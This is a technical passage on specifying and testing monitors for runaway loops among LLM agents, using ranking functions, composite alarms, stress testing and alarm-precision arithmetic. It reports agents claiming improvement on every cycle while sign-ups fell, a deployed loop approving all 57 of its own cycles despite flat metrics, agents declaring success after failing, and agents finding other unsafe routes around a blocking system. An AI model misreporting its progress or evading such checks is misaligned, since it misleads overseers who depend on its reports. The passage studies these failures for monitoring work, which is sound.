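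*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) separates livelock from oscillation, in which a pattern recurs. Oscillations that impede progress are livelocks, but some livelocks never repeat a pattern. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y, another must set y to half of x, and the system notifies each agent whenever the other's number changes. If both numbers start at 8 and the agents act at the same time, both write 4. Each then learns that its answer is out of date and writes 2, then 1, then 0.5, and so on without end. Each write is correct given the number the agent has just read, and no value ever recurs, so an oscillation criterion would not detect the loop.

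If the agents had worked one after the other, two writes would have been enough. Lyu and colleagues solve the problem by ranking the agents before they start and sending notifications only from lower ranks to higher ones. The lower-ranked agent halves its number once. The higher-ranked agent then corrects its own number and stops, because the lower-ranked agent isn't notified of the correction and doesn't react to it.

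A checking tool needs a definition of progress to find livelocks. SPIN, which searches the possible runs of a model of a concurrent system, leaves that definition to the user. According to the *progress* page of the manual for Promela, SPIN's modelling language, the user labels the states in which something useful happens, such as a receiver accepting valid data. Every endless run must return to a labelled state infinitely often, and SPIN can search for cycles that contain no labelled state. In the running example, the user would label the point where an item is closed.

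SPIN reasons about endless runs of a model, whereas an operator sees only the beginning of a real one. A conversation that has been stuck for a week could still close an item in the next minute. A practical substitute is a deadline. If n is the number of messages since an item last closed (or since the start, if none has), the criterion could be:

eventually, n ≥ 10.

After 100 messages, n is 100 in the stuck conversation, so the robustness is 90. In the healthy conversation n is always 0, so the robustness is −10. A run that once went eight messages without closing an item would score −2, which a tester's search can use to identify it as a near miss. The deadline is still a judgement, because a difficult item that needs 15 messages of useful work would set off a false alarm.

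### Ranking functions

A ranking function is a quantity that proves a program will end. Alan Turing used the idea as early as 1949. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, define it as a function f of the program's state. Whenever one pass through the loop takes the program from state s to state s′,

f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s) > f(s′).

If f takes whole-number values, it cannot keep falling without eventually dropping below zero, so the loop must end. The number of open items works as a ranking function for the healthy conversation. It starts at 100 and falls by one with every message, so there can be at most 100 messages. In the stuck conversation it stays at 1, which breaks the second condition.

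The restriction to whole numbers matters because a fraction can always get smaller. In the halving example, x falls in every round but the agents never finish. If they rounded down, both numbers would reach 0 in the fourth round, leaving nothing to correct. Similarly, an agent that reports its task as 90% complete, then 95%, then 97.5% could report progress forever without finishing.

A useful quantity can also get worse before it gets better. Li and colleagues give this loop as an example:

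while x > 0: x = x − y, then y = y + 1.

If the loop starts with x = 10 and y = −3, x takes the values 10, 13, 15, 16, 16, 15, 13, 10, 6, 1 and −5. An alarm on rising x would go off during the first three passes, yet the loop ends from any starting point. No single function of the form ax + by + c is enough to prove that it ends. Li and colleagues instead use two quantities in succession. The first, −y, falls until it is negative, and from then on the second, x, falls.

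They also describe lexicographic ranking functions, which compare lists of numbers the way a dictionary orders words, so that a later number matters only if the earlier ones are equal. This suits agents whose work uncovers more work. Suppose a coding agent has 3 unread files and knows of 5 faults. It reads a file and finds 4 more faults, so the pair goes from (3, 5) to (2, 9). The pair has fallen, despite the extra faults, because its first number is smaller. Fixing a fault then lowers it to (2, 8). If the agent instead kept closing one fault and inventing another, its total of closed faults would grow forever while the pair never fell below its earlier value.

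Nobody can prove that a language model's next message will close an item, so in most agent loops a ranking function can be monitored but doesn't guarantee that the loop will halt. The remaining allowance of turns is an exception, because it falls by one each turn whatever the agents write. Shrivastava used such an allowance to prove that his revision loop halts, and the unbounded code paths that Hou and colleagues found lack one. But the allowance shrinks just as fast in a stuck conversation as in a healthy one, so a measure of progress must also change only when the task advances.

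Even for ordinary programs, good ranking functions can be hard to find. Li and colleagues had a language model propose them for 358 terminating C programs, and a separate verifier accepted a proposal for 333. One of the verifier's checks was that the model had not altered the program to make the proof easier. A conversation has no such verifier, so if the analyst and the checker maintain their own list of open items, either can close an item just by writing that the figure is fine.

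### Who judges progress

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes loops that advance only when there is evidence that an operation produced a meaningful change. That evidence could come from the agent itself, another model that reads its work, or something outside the loop. Park and Choi (2026) compared these three sources in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*.

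The researchers' agent edited a small website to get more sign-ups. After each edit, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up. The result depended on whether the landing page had a clear call to action, how large the page was, how many steps a user had to complete and how long the text was. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before every run the researchers confirmed that the agent could not reach it.

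Each run had six cycles. In a cycle, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The program kept accepted changes and undid rejected ones. The researchers used three evaluators:

- The self-judged version accepted any change that the agent claimed was an improvement.
- The model judge, which was stronger than the agent, read the complete files, the change and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions can reduce sign-ups.
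- The external check accepted a change only if the number of simulated sign-ups rose.

Each evaluator oversaw three runs, or 18 proposed changes. The website started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that did not raise sign-ups | Average sign-ups at the peak | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged | 18 | 10 (56%) | 95.0 | 76.7 |
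| Model judge | 9 | 4 (44%) | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External check | 8 | 0, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of its changes did not raise sign-ups. Because it made the same claim every time, no criterion based on those claims can distinguish good changes from bad ones.

In one self-judged run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104 as the agent removed steps and rewrote the landing page. The agent then added supportive quotations and an email field, and sign-ups fell to 98, 97 and 91, but the loop's record showed six improvements in a row.

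The model judge accepted a styled banner and a list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected three of the eight changes that would have raised them. It could read the size of the page and the length of the text, but nothing in the files showed how users would respond.

In a control experiment, success meant satisfying five visible requirements, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The model judge accepted no useless changes, while half of the changes accepted in the self-judged version were still useless. So a model that reads the work can evaluate it well when the work itself shows whether it succeeded. Park and Choi cite similar findings on coding tasks, where a model judge detected cheating well. They also cite a study by Advani in which no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably detected agents that declared success after failing.

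The external check might have helped by filtering out bad changes or by giving the agent useful numbers. To find out which, the researchers ran another version that told the agent only whether the check had accepted its change. That version ended with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback, so most of the benefit seems to come from the filtering.

The experiment was small, with one agent model and one main task. The judge's 44% is four bad changes out of nine. It accepted 40% of the unhelpful changes and 63% of the helpful ones, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample. The result also depends on how the researchers weighted the simulator's features, since a positive weight for customer quotations could have reversed some verdicts. Their original plan counted an accepted change as false progress only if it left sign-ups exactly the same.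 All three evaluators score zero by that definition, so Park and Choi widened it to include changes that did harm. The wider definition makes more sense, but they adopted it after registering the plan.

### All 57 cycles accepted

The experiment grew out of a real deployment in which an agent loop ran a consumer web service for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged cycles from its own transcript and analysis, and accepted a cycle if the work had produced a new way of analysing the situation. All 57 cycles that it evaluated passed. Meanwhile, the recorded numbers of visitors, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero.

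A service that succeeded every time would also have produced 57 acceptances in a row, so nobody could have detected the problem from the loop's verdicts. The loop detected the stagnation but kept running, because the detection counted as a new analysis.

The operators then moved the decision to a separate process that read the outside records and counted the days since the figures had last changed. Once the count passed a set threshold, the process rejected cycles that produced only analysis. The count serves the same purpose as n in the earlier criterion, but in days instead of messages. The loop then shifted from analysis to releasing changes. Something else may have caused the shift, since this is one anonymous service with no comparison group, and Park and Choi present the case only as their motivation.

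External checks can also stop good work. A rule that accepts only changes that raise sign-ups would reject routine maintenance and any redesign that loses a few sign-ups before gaining many more. The same rule would have accepted the removal of an email-verification step, which the simulator scored as a gain of 7 sign-ups. The model judge rejected that change because it would only increase unverified sign-ups, and a real business might well reject it too. Real visitor numbers are also noisy and arrive late, unlike the exact, immediate numbers from the simulator.

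Measuring progress also does not show how much that progress costs. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports that the cost of tool use rose by a factor of up to 658 while agents completed their tasks almost as often as usual.

### Tasks with no countable progress

Many tasks have no list of items to close. Two agents might be naming a product, negotiating a contract or exploring an open research question, and the work may require a long stretch without a visible result.

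Agreement among agents is an unreliable measure in such cases. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents can agree by coincidence and then change their answers as they continue to reason. Without a precise definition of stable agreement, a system cannot tell temporary agreement from a lasting solution, and many systems stop after a fixed number of rounds. Requiring agreement to last for several rounds would filter out some coincidences, but it would not detect the stuck conversation in which agents agree in every message that somebody should confirm the figure.

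It may be possible to agree on milestones before the work starts. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* describes ResearchLoop, a system that keeps a ledger of research claims and lets the work advance only when the required evidence exists. Showing that a claim is false can also count as progress, because it narrows the question. But someone has to write the claims and evidence requirements in advance, and exploratory work often changes the question.

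If progress can't be defined in a way a program could apply, a person can read samples of the conversation instead. If someone checks every 50 messages, a stuck pair of agents that sends one message a minute wastes at most 50 minutes before the next check. This is slow and takes up someone's time.

Some loops have no goal to measure progress against. The agents in the nine-day relay had instructions to keep replying and asking questions, and they did. Whether the run failed depends on what its owner wanted from it, which can't be measured from the trace. A budget or an end date would at least have limited the run.

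### Herding with capped activity

A group of agents can also go wrong when each agent acts only once. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models and 168,480 simulated agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Every agent saw the titles of the same 48 newly generated songs and chose four. It then read the lyrics of those four and answered yes or no to recommending each one. A yes to any song whose lyrics the agent had read was a valid answer.

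For each model, the researchers created 17 separate populations, called worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had recommended. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, every agent also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. The eight strong-influence worlds were the same, except that the list put the most recommended songs first. The agents sent each other no messages, so these counts were the only feedback between them.

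An influence world could contain at most 2,880 recommendations, four for each of its 720 agents. Each agent answered exactly two prompts in every condition, whether or not the population herded, so a criterion based on the number of prompts per agent could not have detected herding.

The researchers looked instead at each song's share of all recommendations. If p(i) is song i's share in an influence world and q(i) its share in the independent world, the divergence is

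D = Σ p(i) log (p(i) / q(i)).

D is 0 when the shares match. If there are two songs, each with half the recommendations in the independent world, a shift to 90% and 10% gives D = 0.37 using natural logarithms.

Recommendations diverged significantly from the independent baseline for all 13 models under both kinds of influence. Sorting the songs by popularity increased the divergence in 12 of the models. Parallel worlds with the same model and songs also ended up with different favourites, because small early leads reinforced themselves. For every model under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did.

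Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw download counts, later choices moved closer to independent tastes. The models' choices showed no consistent movement in that direction, and under strong influence the average change was near zero.

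The comparison with humans is rough, because people heard and downloaded songs, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The study also doesn't rule out that the models would have corrected themselves in a longer run. More capable models generally diverged less, and none of the 13 is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the strongest current models may herd less on this task. There is no correct song to recommend, so the cascade was a failure only if the recommendations were meant to reflect independent judgement, as they would be if the agents were reviewing job applications or research papers.

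The independent world makes the divergence measurable. A tester can create one by rerunning the agents without the counts. An operator usually has only agents that see the counts, and a strong favourite among them could be a very good song or one that got ahead early by chance. Hiding the counts from a small fraction of agents would provide a baseline, although with 48 songs it would take many agents to estimate each song's share accurately.

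## Combining variables and testing the specification

A limit of ten messages without a closed item separates the stuck conversation from the healthy one, but it causes a false alarm when a difficult item needs 15 useful messages. A second variable can prevent some of these false alarms, although the combined criterion may miss more loops. The combined criterion also needs testing, because ordinary traffic and testers looking for failures can both expose flaws that its author didn't foresee.

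### A composite for the running example

Resource use and progress can be combined in a variable u, the number of tokens the agents have written since an item last closed. It rises by 200 with every message in the stuck conversation and stays at 0 in the healthy one. This is better than dividing total tokens written by items closed, because that ratio is undefined until the first item closes and reacts slowly after that. If the agents close 90 items in 90 messages and then get stuck for another 90, the ratio only doubles, from 200 tokens an item to 400.

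Money would be a worse measure here because each call resends a longer history. At the prices used earlier, the first item in the healthy conversation costs 0.36 cents and the hundredth costs 6.3 cents, though the agents do the same work for each.

The second variable, r, measures near-repetition. It is the average similarity in meaning between the latest message and the nine before it. The composite is:

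eventually, u ≥ 2,000 and r ≥ 0.8 at the same message.

A separate hard cap stops every run at 1,000 messages, ten times the usual length. The formula leaves it out because any long enough job would reach it, and the program should record such a run as cut off, not as a runaway.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends a step limit as a safety net, alongside a check for repeated actions. Its example limit of 25 steps would stop the healthy conversation a quarter of the way through. The repetition check only detects exact matches, so it would never catch the stuck conversation. The guide also lists similarity and progress checks, but leaves them out of its recommended combination.

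### AND and OR

Joining the two conditions with OR instead of AND changes the result for three of these four invented runs:

| Run | u ≥ 2,000 | r ≥ 0.8 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck conversation | Yes | Yes | Caught | Caught |
| 100 similar monthly figures, one closed per message | No | Yes | No alarm | False alarm |
| One hard item that takes 15 varied messages | Yes | No | No alarm | False alarm |
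| Agents that keep changing the subject and close nothing | Yes | No | Missed | Caught |

The last two runs have the same readings, so neither rule can separate them after 15 messages. If the agents in the last run never close an item, the hard cap will eventually stop them.

In general, adding a condition with AND can only remove alarms, whether true or false, and adding one with OR can only add them. George and colleagues tested AND on their stock-market traces when they combined call order with meaning. They did not test OR, but their counts allow an estimate. Call order caught 50 of the 57 bad cycles, meaning caught 52 and the combination caught 49, so OR would have caught about 50 + 52 − 49 = 53. The same calculation gives its false alarms:

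| Rule | Bad cycles missed, out of 57 | False alarms, out of 1,518 healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Call order alone | 7 | 114 |
| Meaning alone | 5 | 267 |
| AND | 8 | About 30 |
| OR (estimate) | About 4 | About 351 |

The estimate is rough because the combined method used a slightly lower similarity threshold.

If the two checks' errors had been independent, AND would have raised only about 20 false alarms. The actual figure of about 30 suggests that a healthy run that triggers one check is more likely to trigger the other, though the lower threshold may explain part of the difference. Requiring more conditions also means missing more loops. Five independent conditions that each catch 95% of loops would together catch only 77%.

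Exclusions work like further AND conditions. Before checking for a missing limit, Hou and colleagues' code scanner discards loops that page through results, read a stream or parse a file. This avoids many false alarms, but it could also discard a real runaway loop that resembles one of these patterns.

### Margins in different units

A tester's search needs a robustness value, which for two conditions joined by AND is the smaller of their margins. The token margin, u − 2,000, is in tokens, while the similarity margin, r − 0.8, has no unit and can never exceed 0.2. The similarity margin therefore usually determines the result when a run meets both conditions, but when a run fails both, the token margin usually determines it because it is hundreds below zero.

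Dividing the token margin by 2,000 and capping the result at 1 puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. If similarity ranges from 0 to 1, dividing its margin by 0.8 when negative and by 0.2 when positive puts it on the same scale.

| u | r | Robustness, original units | Robustness, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.20 | −600 | −0.75 |
| 1,400 | 0.75 | −600 | −0.30 |
| 2,200 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

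In the original units, the search's score does not improve when the messages become much more alike (the first two rows), and it is the same for a loop of 11 messages as for one of 100 (the last two).

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. In their example, an engine's revolutions per minute mask the car's speed. Counting revolutions per hour would worsen the masking, since a threshold of 4,000 would become 240,000. For the agents, measuring u in millions of tokens would instead shrink the margin of −600 to −0.0006, and similarity would determine the result in the first two rows.

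The problem is worse with more conditions. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) describes a search for a way to drive a car into third gear while keeping engine speed and road speed low. Early in the search, the margins are likely to be minus several thousand for engine speed, minus a few tens for road speed, and −1 or −2 for the gear. The search therefore works only on engine speed, although the difficulty is in balancing all three.

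*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) suggests rescaling each signal by its known operating range. Each condition needs its own range. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), the engine condition could reach at most 2,100 and the speed condition at most 50. Dividing a margin of 45 by the engine maximum gives about 0.02, while dividing it by the speed maximum gives 0.9.

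Rescaling also involves judging how much each shortfall matters. The divisors above treat a shortfall of 600 tokens as equivalent to a shortfall of 0.24 in similarity. If the similarity between these agents' messages never falls below 0.5, the divisor for negative similarity margins should be 0.3 instead of 0.8.

A search can avoid combining the margins. Zhang and colleagues' method works on one condition at a time and favours the one whose margin has improved most relative to its starting value. It scores that condition only at moments when the other already holds, which suits the composite because both conditions must hold at the same message. The method's performance hardly changed when they multiplied one signal by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Sato and colleagues instead rank the candidate runs on each condition separately, so the units don't affect the ranking. Their search succeeded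 more often than Breach, an established tool.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, described in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), searches a simulation for likely failures. The tester defines a set of failure states, such as all collisions. At each step, a learning program chooses what the environment does, for example how a pedestrian moves. The simulator then returns the probability of that choice and whether a failure has occurred. The program receives a penalty for each improbable choice and a very large one if the run ends without a failure.

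If the penalty for a choice with probability p is −log p, adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one collision requires three choices with probability 0.2 each, and another requires a single choice with probability 0.001. With natural logarithms, the penalties total 4.8 and 6.9, so the program ranks the first collision, which is eight times as likely, ahead of the second.

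For agents, the environment could include the user's request, tool errors and the order in which messages arrive. The tester would need a probability for each, perhaps estimated from the logs of a real service. Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone involved and can get stuck on a local optimum.

The search also depends on a good definition of failure. Suppose a tester scores each run by its total tokens and limits runs to 400 messages. In the stuck conversation, the agents read about 16 million tokens. If a user asks for a very long report and each message adds a finished section of 1,000 tokens, they read about 80 million. The search will therefore find the long report, even though nothing has gone wrong. The rescaled composite scores the report at −1, because every message closes a section, and the stuck conversation at 0.5 if r is 0.9.

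A search could also exploit the composite by finding a prompt that tells two agents to ask each other the same question until the user returns. The agents would write similar messages and close nothing, so they would score as high as the stuck conversation even though they were doing what the user wanted.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) got a similar result in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians, and counted it as a failure if a car came too close to a pedestrian or to the other car. A pedestrian was to blame in all 25 failures that the search returned, typically for walking up to a car that had already stopped.

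When the researchers rewarded failures for differing from earlier ones, a car was at fault in 10 of the 25. In a separate test with one pedestrian, they counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of rules for safe driving. In most of the resulting collisions, the car had broken the rules for more than a quarter of the run. A similar rule for agents could count a loop only if the task was possible and nobody had asked the agents to keep going. Someone would have to judge both conditions, since conversations have no equivalent of a minimum safe distance.

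Another remedy is to give no credit for exceeding the threshold. Maqbool and Roßmann treated all driving scenarios that met their formula as equally good, which encouraged the search to find varied failures instead of the most extreme one. Testers can also compare two versions of a system, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) did with a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft and the existing one. For an agent, they could look for requests on which the new version loops and the old version finishes. A request for a long report would not qualify, because both versions would write the report.

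### Checking the specification

A planted loop is a failure that the tester builds in. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that searches a grid for unvisited servers and has to mark each one it finds. In one run it never marked the server, so the same search returned the same coordinates three times. A tester could plant this loop by making the marking tool fail silently. The tester should also plant loops with reworded messages, alternating edits or endless retries, to check that the specification catches more than the loop it was written for.

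Planting failures also shows how many of them a search misses. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies searches for task types on which the apparently best way of organising an agent loses its advantage. In simulated data with a planted weakness, the search procedure selected the right task type in 92.1% of trials and confirmed it on separate data in 70.1% of those, so it detected the weakness in 64.6% of trials overall. Finding no loops is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

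Each planted loop should have a matched healthy run with the same agents, tools, message length and message rate. For the running example, the tester could give the checker access to the ledger in one run and block that access in the other. If the specification flags both runs, it is probably detecting the agents' conversational style rather than the loop.

A third check uses a variable withheld from the search, such as the ledger's access log. Suppose the log confirms that 18 of the search's first 20 loops are real, but only 3 of its last 20, even though the last 20 have higher scores. The search has then probably started finding loops that score well on the formula without being real. Cost is a poor variable to withhold, because it mostly follows from the tokens. The withheld variable stops being an independent check once the tester has used it to adjust the thresholds.

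The tasks used to choose thresholds should be separate from those used to evaluate them. When Xu and colleagues compared three ways of organising an agent on 40 customer-service tasks, each run twice, adding a planning and verification step raised success by 3.75 percentage points over the basic agent, or only three more successes out of 80. On 40 other tasks, the step gave no advantage. The sample was too small to rule out a real benefit, but a tester who saw only the first 40 tasks would have had good reason to adopt the extra step.

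Tests on recorded runs cannot show what agents will do after an alarm interrupts them. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Similarly, an agent stopped in one loop could start another.

### Differences between undisturbed runs

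Some differences between runs come from sampling alone. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured this baseline for loops in which a model repeatedly continues its own text. He grouped the texts into a few clusters by their embeddings. When he ran the same prompt twice for 30 steps and changed nothing, the two runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

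Suppose a tester changes an agent's instructions, and half of the changed runs end in a different cluster from the original run. Given this baseline, the change explains only about 15 of those 50 percentage points. With 100 pairs of runs for each figure, a 15-point difference is about twice its standard error, but with 20 pairs it could easily be due to chance. The baseline also depends on the number of clusters. It would be zero with a single cluster and close to 100% with a great many.

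Kaplanski also found that the results depend on which text one embeds. When he embedded only the last reply, 27% of the runs he deliberately disturbed moved to a new cluster and were still there at the end. This fell to about 16% when he embedded the last 4,000 characters, or roughly six or seven steps.

The choice of text window can similarly determine whether the composite works. Suppose messages about the same question have a similarity of 0.9 and messages about different questions 0.3. If r compares each message with the previous nine, and the agents move to a new unanswerable question every eight messages, r never gets above 0.77 and the alarm never goes off. If r compared each message with only the previous three, it would reach 0.9 by the fourth message on each question.

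The amount of history the model received also mattered. Keeping the whole conversation instead of the latest 12,000 characters raised the share of disturbed runs that left their original cluster and ended outside it from about 36% to about 50%. The invented agents' messages are about 700 characters long, so a 12,000-character history would hold only about 17 of them. A test with full history may therefore not predict how the same agents behave in a service that keeps less.

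Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. A tester can measure the baseline for any system by running each starting condition at least twice.

### When runaways are rare

Suppose one run in 1,000 is a runaway, and an operator's alarm has a recall of 0.86, as in the combined method of George and colleagues. Suppose also that it goes off in 5% of healthy runs. In 100,000 runs, it produces:

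- 0.86 × 100 = 86 true alarms
- 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false alarms

The precision is 86 / 5,081, or 1.7%, so the operator has to look at 59 alarms for each real loop.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption. The combined method flagged about 2% of healthy runs, which would give about 1,970 false alarms and a precision of 4.2%. Its precision on the original traces was 62% because 3.6% of those runs were bad. On a test set with equal numbers of planted loops and matched healthy runs, even the alarm with the 5% rate would have a precision of 95%, so precision measured on such a set does not indicate how the alarm will perform in deployment.

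The operator also cannot learn from a search how rare runaways are. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. A search deliberately looks for runaway loops, so finding 25 of them is little evidence of how often they occur in normal use.

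Better recall would hardly help, because even if the alarm caught all 100 runaways, its precision would be only 2%. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 3,500 healthy runs without a false alarm. This estimate uses the rule of thumb that if N healthy runs produce no false alarms, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N.

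Frequent checking makes a low false-alarm rate harder to achieve. If an alarm has a 0.1% chance of going off wrongly at each message, and these chances are independent, about 5% of healthy 50-message runs will set it off.

A second check on the flagged runs would help. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 77 true and 250 false alarms would remain, for a precision of 24%. The result would be worse if both checks tended to make the same mistakes, as the two checks on the stock-market traces may have done. A check that uses different information, such as the ledger's access log, is less likely to repeat the first check's mistakes.

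How much precision an operator needs depends on what the alarm does. If it only triggers an automatic check of the access log, 5,081 alarms may be acceptable. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes 423 hours. If the alarm ends the run, it would end 4,995 healthy runs in order to stop 86 runaways.

The alarm misses the other 14 runaways, which continue until they reach the hard cap. If they resemble the stuck conversation, each reads about 100 million tokens over 1,000 messages and costs about $303 without caching, or roughly $4,200 for all 14.
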